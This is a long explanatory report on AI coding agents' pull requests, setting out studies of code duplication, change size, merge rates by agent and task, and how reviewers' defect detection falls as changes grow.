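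Researchers have to examine the code itself to find what the diff and its description leave out. In *More Code, Less Reuse*, Huang, Jaisri and colleagues (2026) compared the new functions in 617 pull requests to crewAI, a Python project, with the functions already there. The closest match in each request had an average similarity of 0.29 for agents and 0.15 for people. These results come from one repository, and similar functions are not always duplicates. In a larger set of Python projects, reviewers were if anything less negative about agents' requests, which the researchers interpret as a blind spot. Tone is weak evidence for that, since a reviewer can ask for a duplicate to be removed without sounding negative.

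For *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026), Ma, Wang and colleagues built 75 series of five programming tasks in Python libraries, each task with a reference solution that calls existing functions. They ran four models, each with two sets of tools, and left the agent's code in place from one task to the next. The agents read 84 percent of the relevant library code on the first task but only 35 percent on the fifth. The share of series containing a rewritten version of an existing function rose from 14 percent after the first task to 51 percent after the fifth, while the share of tests passed barely changed. The duplication figure cannot fall, because a duplicate stays in the project. Even the best combination of model and tools failed to call 24 percent of the library functions that the reference solutions used. The study did not test people, who might also have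 missed some.

With no information about its earlier work, one of the models reused 30 percent of its own functions where the reference solution did. A short list of the functions' names and what they do raised this to 68 percent, but with the full source code it was 29 percent. The list came with encouragement to reuse the functions and the source code did not, which may explain part of the difference. In all three versions, the model passed 70 to 72 percent of the tests.

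## How large agents' changes are

The size of a change is how much it alters, usually counted in lines added and removed or in files touched. A third option is to count the separate edited places, which correspond roughly to the hunks of a diff. (Diff normally shows three lines of context on each side, so two edits share a hunk if no more than six unchanged lines lie between them.)

Suppose the shop's agent opens three pull requests. The first upgrades the package manager, the program that installs the libraries the shop's software uses. The upgrade regenerates the lock file, which records the exact version of every library, replacing 10,000 lines with 10,000 new ones. The second renames a function that appears once in each of 300 files. The third deletes one line from each of three functions in a single file. Each line checked whether the user was an administrator, so any customer can now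 issue refunds.

| Change | Lines added and removed | Files | Edited places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regenerated lock file | 20,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Rename | 600 | 300 | 300 |
| Access control | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Each column ranks the changes differently, and none puts the access control change first, although it most needs careful review. A sensible reviewer checks which libraries changed in a lock file, and perhaps regenerates it to see if it comes out the same, rather than reading it from top to bottom. A program can make or check the rename. But a reviewer can't judge the three lines deleted in the access control change without knowing who is supposed to issue refunds.

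### Typical and average sizes

By most measures, a typical agent request is about as large as a typical human one. Pham and Ghaleb compared 31,268 closed agent requests from AIDev's curated subset with 6,135 closed human requests and found these medians:

| Median per request | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | 90 | 88 |
| Files | 3 | 4 |
| Directories | 1 | 2 |
| Commits | 1 | 2 |

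The difference in lines is not statistically significant. The others are, but they amount to one file, one directory and one commit.

On average, agents make about four times as many commits per request as people do, even though people make more in the typical request. Ogenrwot and Businge studied merged requests from AIDev and found 440,295 commits in 24,014 agent requests, or about 18 each, and 23,242 commits in 5,081 human requests, fewer than 5 each. The typical and average figures come from samples that are not identical, since one includes rejected requests, but that can hardly explain such a gap. A small number of agent requests with hundreds or thousands of commits probably does.

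The mean number of files changed is also far above the median. Siddiq and colleagues report that agents' security-related requests touched 30.3 files on average, nearly twice as many as their other requests. The other requests must therefore average more than 15 files, while the median for agents is 3. For lines changed, a single lock file can create this kind of gap. If nine requests change 90 lines each and a tenth request changes 20,000, the median is 90 and the mean is 2,081.

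The median size is the better guide to how large a request a reviewer can expect. The mean is more useful for planning, because multiplying it by the number of requests gives the total amount of code. The number of requests can rise quickly. Li and colleagues found a developer who submitted 164 agent requests in three days, after submitting 176 without an agent in three years.

Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, compared commits rather than pull requests in projects that use agents, and found that AI-assisted commits tended to be larger than human ones. A quarter of the AI-assisted commits added 114 lines or more, and commits adding one to five lines were 36 percent less common than among human commits. This fits with Pham and Ghaleb's medians, because if agents put about the same number of lines into a request but divide them into fewer commits, each commit will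 be larger.

The disagreement about Claude Code is harder to resolve. Pham and Ghaleb note that an earlier comparison, *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (M. Watanabe and colleagues, 2026), found that Claude Code's requests introduced more code than human ones. Both results may be right, because Codex wrote 65 percent of the agent requests in the curated subset and Claude Code only 1.4 percent, so the median of 90 lines barely reflects Claude Code's requests. Claude Code may also get bigger jobs. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) suggests that requests from Claude Code and Copilot take longer to merge than Codex's, possibly because developers more often give those two agents complex tasks with larger changes.

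The number of commits also varies with the kind of task. In Pham and Ghaleb's data, documentation pull requests had about 26 percent fewer commits than those for new features, and test pull requests had 28 percent fewer, while refactoring, which restructures code without changing what it does, had 15 percent more. Documentation and tests made up 19 percent of agents' pull requests, which would lower agents' average number of commits by only about 5 percent, so the mix of tasks explains little of the difference between agents and people.

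### Are changes getting larger?

AIDev's pull requests end in July 2025, and the newest figures on growth come from companies. DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026) uses data from over 400 organisations that measure their developers' work with DX's software. Their median pull request grew from 44 lines in July 2025 to 72 in June 2026. This 64 percent rise is large but some way short of the near doubling in the title.

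DX attributes the growth in pull request size to AI writing wordier code than people do. Developers at these companies estimated that AI wrote 51.9 percent of their code in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 27.4 percent in DX's analysis of the first quarter. The timing is consistent with DX's explanation, but DX measured all pull requests together and did not separate agents' from people's. The growth could also come from developers handing an agent a whole feature that they used to submit in four parts, which would raise the median even if the total amount of code stayed the same.

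An agent's change can be as large as a whole program. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, July 2026) describes how Claude, supervised by one engineer, moved Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, to the programming language Rust in 11 days. Bun had about 535,000 lines, as many as 7,400 of DX's median pull requests. A team inspecting it at Fagan's pace would need about 50,000 person-hours. A line-by-line diff is also of little use for a port, since nearly every line changes. It makes more sense to run the old and new programs on the same inputs and compare the results.

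### Size and the chance of a merge

Large changes are merged less often, but it is unclear how much of this is because of their size. *The Dose Makes the Agent* (Destefanis, de Souza Santos and colleagues, 2026) treats the size of a change as a dose and relates it to the probability of a merge and to friction in review. According to Farrag, the paper found a negative relation for every agent.

The result is more convincing because it holds for each agent separately. Pooled data can mislead, since Codex's requests are merged far more often than Copilot's. If Copilot also gets the larger tasks, large changes will be merged less often in the pooled data even if size makes no difference for either agent. The mix of agents can even reverse a result. In the 71,677 requests covered by *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data* (2026), a gap associated with co-authorship went from 21.8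 percentage points in one direction to 23.7 in the other when Codex was left out.

In the pooled data, a request's size is only weakly related to whether it is merged. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) compared merged and unmerged requests in the curated subset using Cliff's delta. Across all possible pairs of an unmerged and a merged request, this is the share in which the unmerged one is larger minus the share in which it is smaller. It was 0.17 for lines and 0.10 for files. Ignoring ties, the unmerged request had more lines in about 58 of every 100 pairs, compared with the 50 expected by chance.

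The paper also reports a logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of a merge change with each characteristic while the others stay fixed. The coefficient for extra lines, −0.0000028, implies that the odds drop by 0.28 percent for every thousand lines. The paper's text describes a drop of about 1 percent per line, which can't be right, since a 500-line request would then have less than a hundredth of the odds of a tiny one. A hundred extra files lower the odds by about 10 percent, and a single failed CI check lowers them by 15 percent. The line estimate is probably too small to describe ordinary requests, because the model assumes that each line has the same effect and a few very large changes pull the estimate towards zero.

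Other studies disagree about which measure matters. Pham and Ghaleb found that each additional commit was associated with 5 percent lower odds of a merge, but found no significant association for files or directories. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (Nachuma and Zibran, 2026) found that larger changes were merged less often, even after controlling for the agent and whether anyone had reviewed the request. The number of commits made no significant difference in its models after accounting for review and for force pushes, which replace a branch's history.

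There are several reasons not to read any of these results as the effect of size:

- Hard tasks tend to need more code and are also easier to get wrong. A small patch for the same hard problem might have failed too.
- Review can make a change larger. If a reviewer asks for tests and another fix, the agent adds lines and commits to a request that was already in trouble.
- Some requests never had a reviewer to put off. Russo found that 57.7 percent of merged agent requests in the curated subset were merged within six minutes.
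- Projects differ in what they accept and in how large their changes usually are.

Other errors can make the effect of size look smaller than it is. Copilot's abandoned drafts can have empty diffs, which count as very small unmerged changes and lower the merge rate for small changes. Also, if large changes fail more CI checks or get fewer reviews *because* they are large, a model that controls for checks and reviews will understate the effect of size.

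How a study defines size also matters. Siddiq and colleagues conclude that size explains much of the gap in merge rates between agents' security requests and their other requests, but for that analysis they measured size by the length of the description, counting more than 69 words as large. By that measure, the access control change above could easily count as large and the lock file as small.

A convincing test would give some reviewers a piece of work as one pull request, give others the same work split into several, and compare the outcomes.

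### Splitting a large change

Many reviewers would prefer smaller pull requests. One maintainer in Ehsani and colleagues' sample turned down an agent's pull request, saying they "would really prefer smaller granular PRs". Reviewers tend to find a smaller share of the defects in larger changes, and a team can revert a small pull request without losing the rest of the work.

The simplest way to split a change is into independent requests that each start from the main branch, but these may conflict. Around four in five agent requests in AIDev's curated subset were open at the same time as another agent request in the same repository. When researchers replayed the merges of 747 such pairs, one from each repository, Git reported conflicts in 19.8 percent of the pairs from a single agent and 41.7 percent of those from two different agents. Pairs from different agents made up only 0.5 percent of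 the total. In nearly 42 percent of the conflicts, both requests had added the same file, or one had deleted a file that the other had edited.

If each pair of pull requests had an independent 19.8 percent chance of conflict, a set of five, which contains ten pairs, would merge cleanly only about one time in nine. This is a rough estimate, because real conflicts are not independent and most of the replayed pairs were not parts of one change. Parts of the same feature may well conflict more often than the replayed pairs did, because they tend to touch neighbouring code.

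A stack avoids conflicts between the pieces by putting them in order. Each request starts from the branch of the one before it, and its diff shows only what it adds. Suppose the shop wants to start delivering on Saturdays, and its code still has the two copies of the delivery rule. The agent could submit three requests:

1. Add tests that record what `next_delivery_day` does now.
2. Make the confirmation email call that function, and delete the duplicate.
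3. Allow Saturdays.

The first two should change nothing that customers see, and the reviewer can check them with that in mind. The third may be a single line, but only it needs a business decision. If all three were combined in one diff, the reviewer would have to find that line among the tests.

The drawback of stacking is that later requests depend on earlier ones. If the reviewer of the second request wants a different function name, the agent has to update the third as well, and if she rejects the second, the third may no longer work. Every layer also has to incorporate changes that other people merge into the main branch while the stack waits. Updating a stack often means rewriting the history of its branches and force-pushing them. Nachuma and Zibran found that requests with force pushes during review were less likely to be merged, possibly because reviewers lose track of what they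 have already read. Copilot opens one request per task, so a stack of three requires three tasks, which somebody has to put in order.

Splitting a large change into smaller requests can also increase the total number of review cycles. Greptile (2026), which sells an AI code reviewer, reports that requests with 1,000 or more lines went through an average of 3.54 review cycles before merging, compared with 1.91 for those with 50 to 199 lines. At those rates, ten requests of 100 lines would need about 19 cycles in total, while one request of 1,000 lines would need three or four. Each cycle should take less time for the smaller requests and may catch more, but somebody has to return to the work more often.

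CI also has to run for each pull request. Effect's *Astra vs. The Boys* describes a contributor to Effect, an open-source library, who set his agents to look for bugs. A maintainer had asked him not to send a hundred pull requests a day, so he gave his agent a target of 99. The project received 207 in three days, and testing them used up its quota on GitHub's machines.

Some maintainers prefer one large request. Another agent request in Ehsani and colleagues' sample was closed because a newer one combined all the related changes.

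## How many defects reviewers find as a change grows

The best-known advice on the size of a change is to keep it under 200 lines, or 400 at most. It comes from a study at Cisco published in 2006 by SmartBear, which sold Cisco its review tool. Later experiments measured more directly how size, reading speed and the order of files affect what reviewers find. They all used code from before coding agents, so applying their results to code written by agents requires some extra assumptions.

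### The study behind the 200-line limit

For ten months, 50 Cisco developers on three continents reviewed every change to MeetingPlace, the company's audio and video conferencing software. *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, SmartBear's own summary on AgileConnection, reports 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines. That is an average of 1,280 lines per review, more than three times the maximum SmartBear later recommended.

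SmartBear found that reviewers caught far fewer defects per line when a review covered more than 200 lines. Fast readers also caught few defects per line, and the company advised against reading more than 400 to 500 lines an hour. Its advice to stop after an hour follows from this speed limit and its limit of 400 lines per review, since reading 400 lines at 400 lines an hour takes an hour.

SmartBear's data on defects come from a random sample of 300 of its 2,500 reviews. *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, Conley's account of the full chapter in SmartBear's book, explains that the company did not consider the defects logged in its tool reliable, so it read the discussions in the sampled reviews instead. It counted as a defect any change to the code that would not have happened without the review, so a better variable name counts as much as a security hole. Reviewers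 found no defects in 61 percent of the sample, and at least one in the other 117 or so reviews.

This was also a field study that did not randomly assign small and large changes to reviewers. A 2,000-line change may differ from a 50-line one in what it does and who wrote it, as well as in length.

### Defects per line, comments per line and the share found

A low defect density can mean that the reviewer missed a lot or that there was little to find. To learn what gets past review, one needs the defect detection rate, the share of the existing defects that reviewers find. The numbers in this table are invented:

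| | Small change | Large change, few defects | Large change, many defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Defects present | 5 | 20 | 50 |
| Defects found | 3 | 12 | 12 |
| Review comments | 20 | 80 | 80 |
| Defects found per 1,000 lines | 30 | 12 | 12 |
| Comments per 1,000 lines | 200 | 80 | 80 |
| Share of existing defects found | 60% | 60% | 24% |

The reviewer does equally well in the first two columns. The density falls by more than half between them because the larger change has fewer defects per line, which may be because much of it is repetitive. In the last column, she misses three quarters of the defects. A review tool records only the defects that someone found, so its data for the two large changes would be identical.

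SmartBear's density has another problem. It equals the defects found per hour divided by the lines read per hour. Conley reports that in the Cisco data, reading speed showed no clear relation to review size. Defects found per hour did not depend much on size either, and were under 20 in 94 percent of reviews. If neither rate changes with size, density shouldn't change much. The chapter mentions that a few small reviews had especially high numbers of defects found per hour, which may account for part of the drop in density. Very small changes can also produce extreme densities, since a single defect in ten lines makes 100 per 1,000.

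Comments are an even weaker guide. The 2015 Microsoft paper *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* pointed out that only about 15 percent of review comments indicate a possible defect. Entropic Thoughts' *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs* objects that this figure doesn't measure the detection rate. The table supports the objection, since in all three columns 15 percent of the comments concern a defect.

The total number of defects found can mislead in the opposite direction. An earlier study of open-source projects found that reviewers reported more defects in larger changes. But larger changes may contain more defects, so reviewers could report more of them while also missing a greater share.

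### An experiment with known defects

To measure what share of defects reviewers find, researchers need to know which defects a change contains, so they usually plant them themselves. *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance* (Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, 2019) did this with three changes to jEdit, an open-source text editor. Fifty people, 46 of them professionals, reviewed a small change as a warm-up and then two large ones in random order. None had contributed to jEdit. They used a browser-based review tool and knew they were supposed to look for code that would not work correctly.

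The densities and reading speeds in this table follow from the averages in the paper:

| | Small change | Large change A | Large change B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines shown | 31 | 490 | 233 |
| Files | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Defects present | 3 | 9 | 10 |
| Defects found, on average | 1.76 | 3.16 | 3.5 |
| Defects found per 1,000 lines | 57 | 6 | 15 |
| Share of defects found | 59% | 35% | 35% |
| Average review time | 8.5 minutes | 23.9 minutes | 26.9 minutes |
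| Lines read per hour | 219 | 1,233 | 520 |

Reviewers found 59 percent of the defects in the small change and 35 percent in the large ones. That drop is considerable, but density exaggerates it badly, falling by a factor of nine from the small change to change A. Density also makes reviewers look more than twice as good on change B as on change A, although they found the same share of defects in both.

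The gap could exist because the large changes happened to contain defects that were harder to spot. Baum and colleagues therefore planted one type of defect in both the small change and change A, a function call with two arguments in the wrong order. In the small change, when the user drags a column to a new place, the call passes the new position before the old one, but the function expects the old one first. A reviewer has to compare the call with the function's definition to notice. Of the 50 reviewers, 38 (76 percent) found this defect. Of the 25 who got change A as their first large review, nine (36 percent) found one of the swaps there. Ten of those 25 found the swap in the small change but none in change A, and nobody did the reverse.

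Reviewers always saw the small change first, so tiredness could explain part of the gap. It probably doesn't explain much, because they found the swapped arguments about as often in their second large review as in their first. The gap may also look too small because 24 people gave up during the first large review and 13 during the second, and those who stayed were presumably more patient.

It is less clear why the share falls. Baum and colleagues suspected that large changes overload working memory, the short-term store used to combine pieces of information. To test this, they measured the working memory of 45 of the participants by having them memorise letters between sums. People with better scores found more of the defects that require combining several parts of the code, though the correlation was small, at 0.24. For other defects it was practically zero. If overload caused the drop,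 the share should have fallen most for people with low scores, but the researchers found no reliable sign of that. They leave open whether reviewers of the large changes were overwhelmed or just tried less hard.

### Reading speed

Another possible explanation, based on the bottom rows of the table, is that reviewers spent less time per line on the large changes. Change A had 16 times as many lines as the small change, but reviewers spent less than three times as long on it. They spent about 16 seconds per line on the small change, three on change A and seven on change B. Perhaps they would have found 59 percent of the defects in the large changes too if they had spent more time on them.

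Of the factors Baum and colleagues measured, review time was the strongest predictor of how many defects a reviewer found, ahead of experience and working memory. But finding more defects can also make a review longer, because the reviewer has to stop and describe each one. Careful people may also read slowly and find more defects for reasons that have little to do with speed.

Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, partly addressed this problem by adjusting for each developer's ability. They analysed two sets of programs, 371 and 246, from the Personal Software Process, a training method in which developers record their own time and defects. Developers also log the defects they find when they later test their programs, so the records can be used to estimate what share a review caught, excluding defects that never surfaced. Reading speed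 made a significant difference even after the adjustment. At 200 lines an hour or slower, developers found more than half of the defects in their code and nearly two thirds of those in their designs. *Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost* (2016), a later analysis of the same kind of data, reported that design reviews caught 53 percent of design defects.

These developers were reviewing their own programs, so they knew what each line was for. Someone reviewing another person's pull request has to work that out first, so 200 lines an hour may be too fast. That rate is already well below SmartBear's limit of 400 to 500.

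Speed in lines per hour can't fully explain the share of defects found either, because reviewers went through change A more than twice as fast as change B and found the same share. Both changes had seven files, but much of change A was moved code, which takes little time to read, while change B had more complicated logic. The 35 percent may have more to do with how many separate things a reviewer had to understand than with the number of lines.

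How a team should handle a 1,000-line change depends on whether reviewers miss defects because of its length or because they spend too little time on it. If the length itself is the problem, splitting the change into ten requests should help. If the problem is time, ten requests that get three minutes each are no better than one that gets half an hour, and the team should set aside five hours, at 200 lines an hour. A person can hardly review for that long in one sitting, so a size limit may still be useful as a reminder to stop. An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving some reviewers of a large change enough time for every line and making sure they use it.

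### Files and their order

Reviewers may also pay less attention to the last files in a change. GitHub lists changed files alphabetically, and most people start at the top. Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) tested in *First Come First Served* whether file order affects which defects reviewers find. They had 106 people review the same five short Java files, with one defect in the first file and another in the last. For about half of the reviewers, the researchers renamed the files so that these two swapped places. The size of the change stayed the same, so only the position could make a difference.

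One of the defects was nearly identical to the shop's shipping bug. The documentation promised a discount to customers from membership level 2, but the code checked for levels above 2. When the file with this defect came first, 34 of 56 reviewers (61 percent) found the defect, compared with 18 of 50 (36 percent) when the file came last.

The other defect was a missing `break`, a statement that keeps the program from running on into the next case. When its file came first, 52 percent of reviewers found the defect, compared with 43 percent when the file came last. The difference is in the same direction but small enough to be due to chance. On average, reviewers had the first file on their screens for 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Nearly three quarters believed the file's position had not affected them.

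The result is often overstated. Fregnan and colleagues report 64 percent lower *odds* of finding the discount defect when it was in the last file. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, write that bugs in the first file are 64 percent more likely to be detected. This confuses odds with probabilities and omits the defect for which position made no clear difference.

There is much more evidence on comments. Fregnan and colleagues also examined 219,476 pull requests from 138 Java projects and found that later files got fewer comments, even after accounting for the number of changed lines and for test files, which attract few comments and tend to come late in the alphabet. Shape of Code's *Impact of number of files on number of review comments* (2022) puts the decline in their data at around 16 percent per file. At that rate, the fifth file gets half as many comments as the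 first. *Assessing the Impact of File Ordering Strategies on Code Review Process* (2023) compared alphabetical with random order to check the finding. Rahman and colleagues cite follow-up work that found the same pattern in companies' private projects.

*Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews* (Bosu, Greiler and Bird, 2015) analysed 1.5 million review comments from five Microsoft projects. The more files a change touched, the smaller the share of comments that were useful to its author. The share of useful comments also rose steeply during a reviewer's first year at the company and then levelled off. Neither result measures how many defects reviewers missed, since a useful comment may be about naming, and a reviewer who found the only serious bug may also have left comments that weren't useful.

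Rahman and colleagues tried to measure missed defects as well as review comments, using 330,343 merged pull requests from 182 projects. Each additional file in a pull request lowered the odds of any given file receiving a comment by 8.7 percent, so going from three files to 13 lowers them by about 60 percent. To find missed defects, they looked at the next pull request that changed the same file. If it contained a bug fix to that file, they assumed that the earlier review had missed a bug.

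By this measure, reviewers had missed something in 57 percent of the files. The figure was 56.7 percent for files in first position and 61.5 percent for those in thirtieth, but only requests with at least 30 files have a thirtieth, so this comparison mixes position with size. The figure was over 60 percent for requests with two or three files and over 59 percent for those with 20 or more, but only 35.1 percent for those with ten. The researchers suggest that very small requests give reviewers too little context and very large ones give them too much to read.

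That may be so, but the measure is loose. The bug that somebody fixes next may be years older than the change under review, or a later commit may count as a fix only because its message contains the word "fix". Small pull requests may also disproportionately change files that already have problems and would soon need another fix however carefully people had reviewed the last change. The 57 percent is a share of files that somebody changed again, so it is not a detection rate. Size also explains very little about which files needed a fix.

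Files with review comments were slightly more likely to need a bug fix later than files without. Reviewers probably comment more on difficult code, which has more bugs, so this difference doesn't show that comments are pointless.

Sorting the files differently might help, but the evidence is still poor. Baum and colleagues showed some participants related pieces of code together and others the same pieces in a deliberately bad order. Participants tended to find more defects per hour with the better order, but the differences were not statistically significant, and the experiment had fewer than the 60 participants it needed.

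### Splitting the same work in two

Baum's experiment compared different changes, so it does not show what happens when a team splits one. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, Di Biase and colleagues (2019) had 28 developers and students review the same change to a small version of the game Pac-Man with about 3,000 lines of code. The change added behaviour for an enemy and restructured a method in all the enemy classes. One group got both parts in a single pull request, and the other got them as two requests. The change came to about 100 lines in seven files, and the researchers had planted three defects in it.

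The participants first had to add three small features to the game, so they knew the code better than Baum's reviewers did. They worked on GitHub, where they could open the rest of the project, and recorded their screens.

People who got two requests reported fewer false positives, meaning problems in code that was fine. The paper's list of contributions includes no other measured benefit, such as a higher number of defects found. With 14 people in each group and three defects, only a large difference in defects found would have been visible. The unsplit request was also only 100 lines, well under SmartBear's limit, so splitting a request of 1,000 lines might help more. In an earlier study by Tao and Kim, however, students did better on review tasks when the changes were separated, and took about as long.

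Reducing false positives is worthwhile because each one takes up the author's time, and a coding agent may also change correct code in response.

Splitting can also hide defects. To notice the swapped arguments in jEdit, reviewers had to see both the function and the call. If the function had arrived in one diff and the call in a later one, each would have looked fine on its own. The reviewer could still have opened the function's file while reviewing the call, but only if she thought to do it. Cutting a change every 200 lines carries this risk, but separating unrelated work, as di Biase and colleagues did, avoids it.

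### Applying this to agents

The research above supports reasonably well the claim that reviewers find a smaller share of the defects in larger changes, at least up to about 500 lines. The case is weaker for the claims that agents' changes are large and that more defects therefore get through when agents write the code.

A typical agent change is 90 lines long, about the same as a person's and far below the 200-line limit. The largest change in any of the experiments had 490 lines, so they provide little evidence about the few enormous changes. Reading 20,000 lines at 200 an hour would take 100 hours, and it seems unlikely that anyone spends that long.

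Reading time is a bigger concern for the typical request. Ninety lines take 27 minutes to read at 200 lines an hour, and 11 minutes at SmartBear's upper limit of 500. But more than half of the merged agent requests in Russo's data were merged within six minutes. Unless the developers had read the code beforehand, keeping those requests small did not help much.

Agents also explain their changes, which may affect how people read them. In about 15 percent of the Cisco reviews, the author had added notes to guide the reviewer through the code, and reviewers found hardly any defects in those reviews. AgileConnection suggests that authors may have noticed their own mistakes while writing the notes, or that the notes may have led reviewers to check the explanation and stop thinking about the code. SmartBear read 300 of these reviews, saw many reviewers arguing with the notes, and concluded that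 the authors had caught their mistakes. Conley finds the second explanation more convincing from experience, and points out that the study doesn't report how often reviewers found defects in annotated lines. An agent can write a confident description without any person rereading the code, so the description may still mislead reviewers even though no author has caught mistakes while writing it.

Agents' code may also contain different defects from those in the experiments. The researchers planted mistakes such as missed boundary cases, swapped arguments and a forgotten `break`. An agent that runs tests and a linter before submitting its work should catch some of these, leaving reviewers mostly with those that tests miss. If those are harder to find, reviewers would detect a smaller share of the defects in agents' code than they did in the experiments.

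Farrag summarises a study by Haider and Zimmermann in which functional correctness was the most common theme of review comments on agents' pull requests, ahead of refactoring, documentation and style. That sounds like the kind of defect in the experiments, but a language model sorted the comments, with one person checking it, and comments only cover defects that somebody noticed. Another study that Farrag summarises found that functional failures dominated among rejected agent pull requests with review comments, though most rejected requests had no comments on particular lines.

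These experiments did not test for other problems with agents' code. Baum's reviewers could find every planted defect from the code in front of them, but studying every line of the shop's email change would not tell a reviewer that another file already contained the delivery rule. Knowing the codebase helps with such problems. Farrag cites research on human-written code in which modules had more defects after release when more of their reviewers lacked expertise in them.

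Finally, the number of defects that get through depends on how many there were:

defects that pass = lines × defects per line × (1 − share found)

Suppose that a developer's code has 40 defects per 1,000 lines and an agent's has 20. These defect rates are invented, but the percentages that reviewers find below come from Baum's experiment. If the developer submits 1,000 lines in small changes, reviewers find 59 percent of the defects and miss about 16. If the agent submits 1,000 lines in large changes, reviewers find 35 percent and miss 13, so the agent's code still has fewer defects after a worse review. But if the agent needs 2,000 lines for the same feature, reviewers miss 26.

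## What a merged pull request shows

A merge rate is the share of pull requests that a project has merged, and it depends on whether the total includes requests that are still open. Suppose agents open 100 pull requests in the shop's repository. A month later, the team has merged 60, closed 20 without merging and left 20 open. The merge rate is 60 percent of all requests, or 75 percent of the 80 closed ones (a merged request also counts as closed). The lower figure counts open requests as failures, while the higher one excludes them and so overstates the agents' success if people tend to put off the requests they don't like.

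The choice can change which agent looks better. Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026), in *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, counted the outcomes of the 8,106 bug fixes in AIDev's curated subset, which covers the first seven months of 2025. The rates for closed requests follow from their counts:

| Agent | Merged | Closed unmerged | Open | Merge rate, all requests | Merge rate, closed requests |
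|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 3,539 | 616 | 183 | 81.6% | 85.2% |
| Cursor | 281 | 84 | 46 | 68.4% | 77.0% |
| Claude Code | 66 | 25 | 24 | 57.4% | 72.5% |
| Devin | 536 | 675 | 38 | 42.9% | 44.3% |
| GitHub Copilot | 845 | 713 | 435 | 42.4% | 54.2% |
| All | 5,267 | 2,113 | 726 | 65.0% | 71.4% |

Devin's merge rate for bug fixes is half a percentage point higher than Copilot's when all pull requests are counted, but ten points lower when only closed ones are, because more than a fifth of Copilot's bug fixes were still open.

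### Rates by agent and task

An agent's merge rate also depends on the work people give it. In this invented example, agent B does better than agent A on both kinds of task, yet agent A has a much higher rate overall because most of its requests are documentation, which projects merge readily:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 72 of 80 merged (90%) | 19 of 20 merged (95%) |
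| Bug fixes | 8 of 20 merged (40%) | 40 of 80 merged (50%) |
| All requests | 80 of 100 merged (80%) | 59 of 100 merged (59%) |

The next table gives the real rates for the curated subset, as percentages of all requests. The overall rates come from Ehsani and colleagues, and the rates for each task come from *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026). "Performance" means making code run faster.

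| Agent | All tasks | Documentation | Tests | New features | Bug fixes | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 83 | 92 | 84 | 81 | 82 | 68 |
| Cursor | 65 | 74 | 62 | 60 | 68 | 46 |
| Claude Code | 59 | 75 | 50 | 57 | 57 | 67 |
| Devin | 54 | 71 | 50 | 54 | 43 | 35 |
| GitHub Copilot | 43 | 61 | 37 | 38 | 42 | 27 |

Claude Code's figures for tests and performance come from only six and three pull requests, respectively, so they are very weak evidence. Among these tasks, the other agents do best on documentation and worst on performance.

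The mix of tasks doesn't explain why Codex's merge rate is so much higher than Copilot's. Bug fixes make up two fifths of Copilot's requests and one fifth of Codex's, but with Codex's mix of tasks and its own merge rate for each type, Copilot would still have had about 43 percent of its requests merged. A likelier reason is that Copilot opened drafts early, so every failed attempt became an unmerged request, while a developer using Codex could discard a bad result before anyone else saw it.

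Merge rates also depend on which projects receive the requests. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* covers closed requests in popular Python projects up to 20 November 2025. In projects with at least two requests from the agent in question, developers merged 91 percent of Codex's requests and 79 percent of Claude Code's. The researchers then fitted a model that gives each repository its own baseline, so that a few projects with hundreds of easily merged requests count for less. The model estimates merge rates of 84 percent for Claude Code and 74 percent for Codex, and it also reverses the order of Copilot and Cursor. Neither gap is statistically significant in the model, and Claude Code's estimate rests on 191 requests in 22 repositories. Neither the raw rates nor the model's estimates are good evidence that Claude Code or Codex is the better agent.

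Russo compared agents' and people's requests in the same 280 repositories to measure how much projects differ. The variance between repositories in the tendency to reject a request was 2.4 times as large for agents as for people. Waiting times also vary more for agents' requests. In a repository one standard deviation slower than average, agents' requests typically wait about 2.8 times as long as usual and people's about 2.2 times. Some of this variation may have little to do with review, because the size of requests also varies more between repositories for agents than for people.

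### Agents and people

Most comparisons find that projects merge agents' requests less often than people's. Li and colleagues reported this for the first version of AIDev. Siddiq and colleagues summarise a study of Claude Code in 157 open-source projects, which accepted 83.8 percent of the agent's requests and 91.0 percent of people's. In the Python projects, the merge rate for people's closed requests stayed between 84 and 86 percent throughout, while the agents' combined rate reached 78 percent.

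A newer study, *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026), looked at pull requests to files that describe servers and networks, and counted separately the agspent requests that did not disclose an agent's involvement. Projects merged 87.4 percent of these and 78.9 percent of the human requests, a lead of 8.5 points for the agents. Within the same repositories, however, the agents trailed by 4.0 points. The likely reason is that the undisclosed agent requests went mainly to repositories that merge nearly everything. For example, a lone developer who accepts all of her own agent's work raises the agents' average, while a large project with strict reviewers and few agent requests mostly lowers the human average.

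Agents' merge rate therefore seems to be a few percentage points lower than people's when both submit to the same project. The figures leave out projects that refuse pull requests from agents. As *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* points out, a project that turns pull requests off disappears from every later sample. AIDev also has no data on repositories that successfully forbid agents' pull requests, where the agents' merge rate would be zero.

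### Why projects reject agents' requests

In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) checked by hand whether rejection meant the code was bad. They took closed agent requests from projects with at least 500 stars, removed those that only bots had reviewed, and examined 353 of the rejected ones. Two people classified each request independently.

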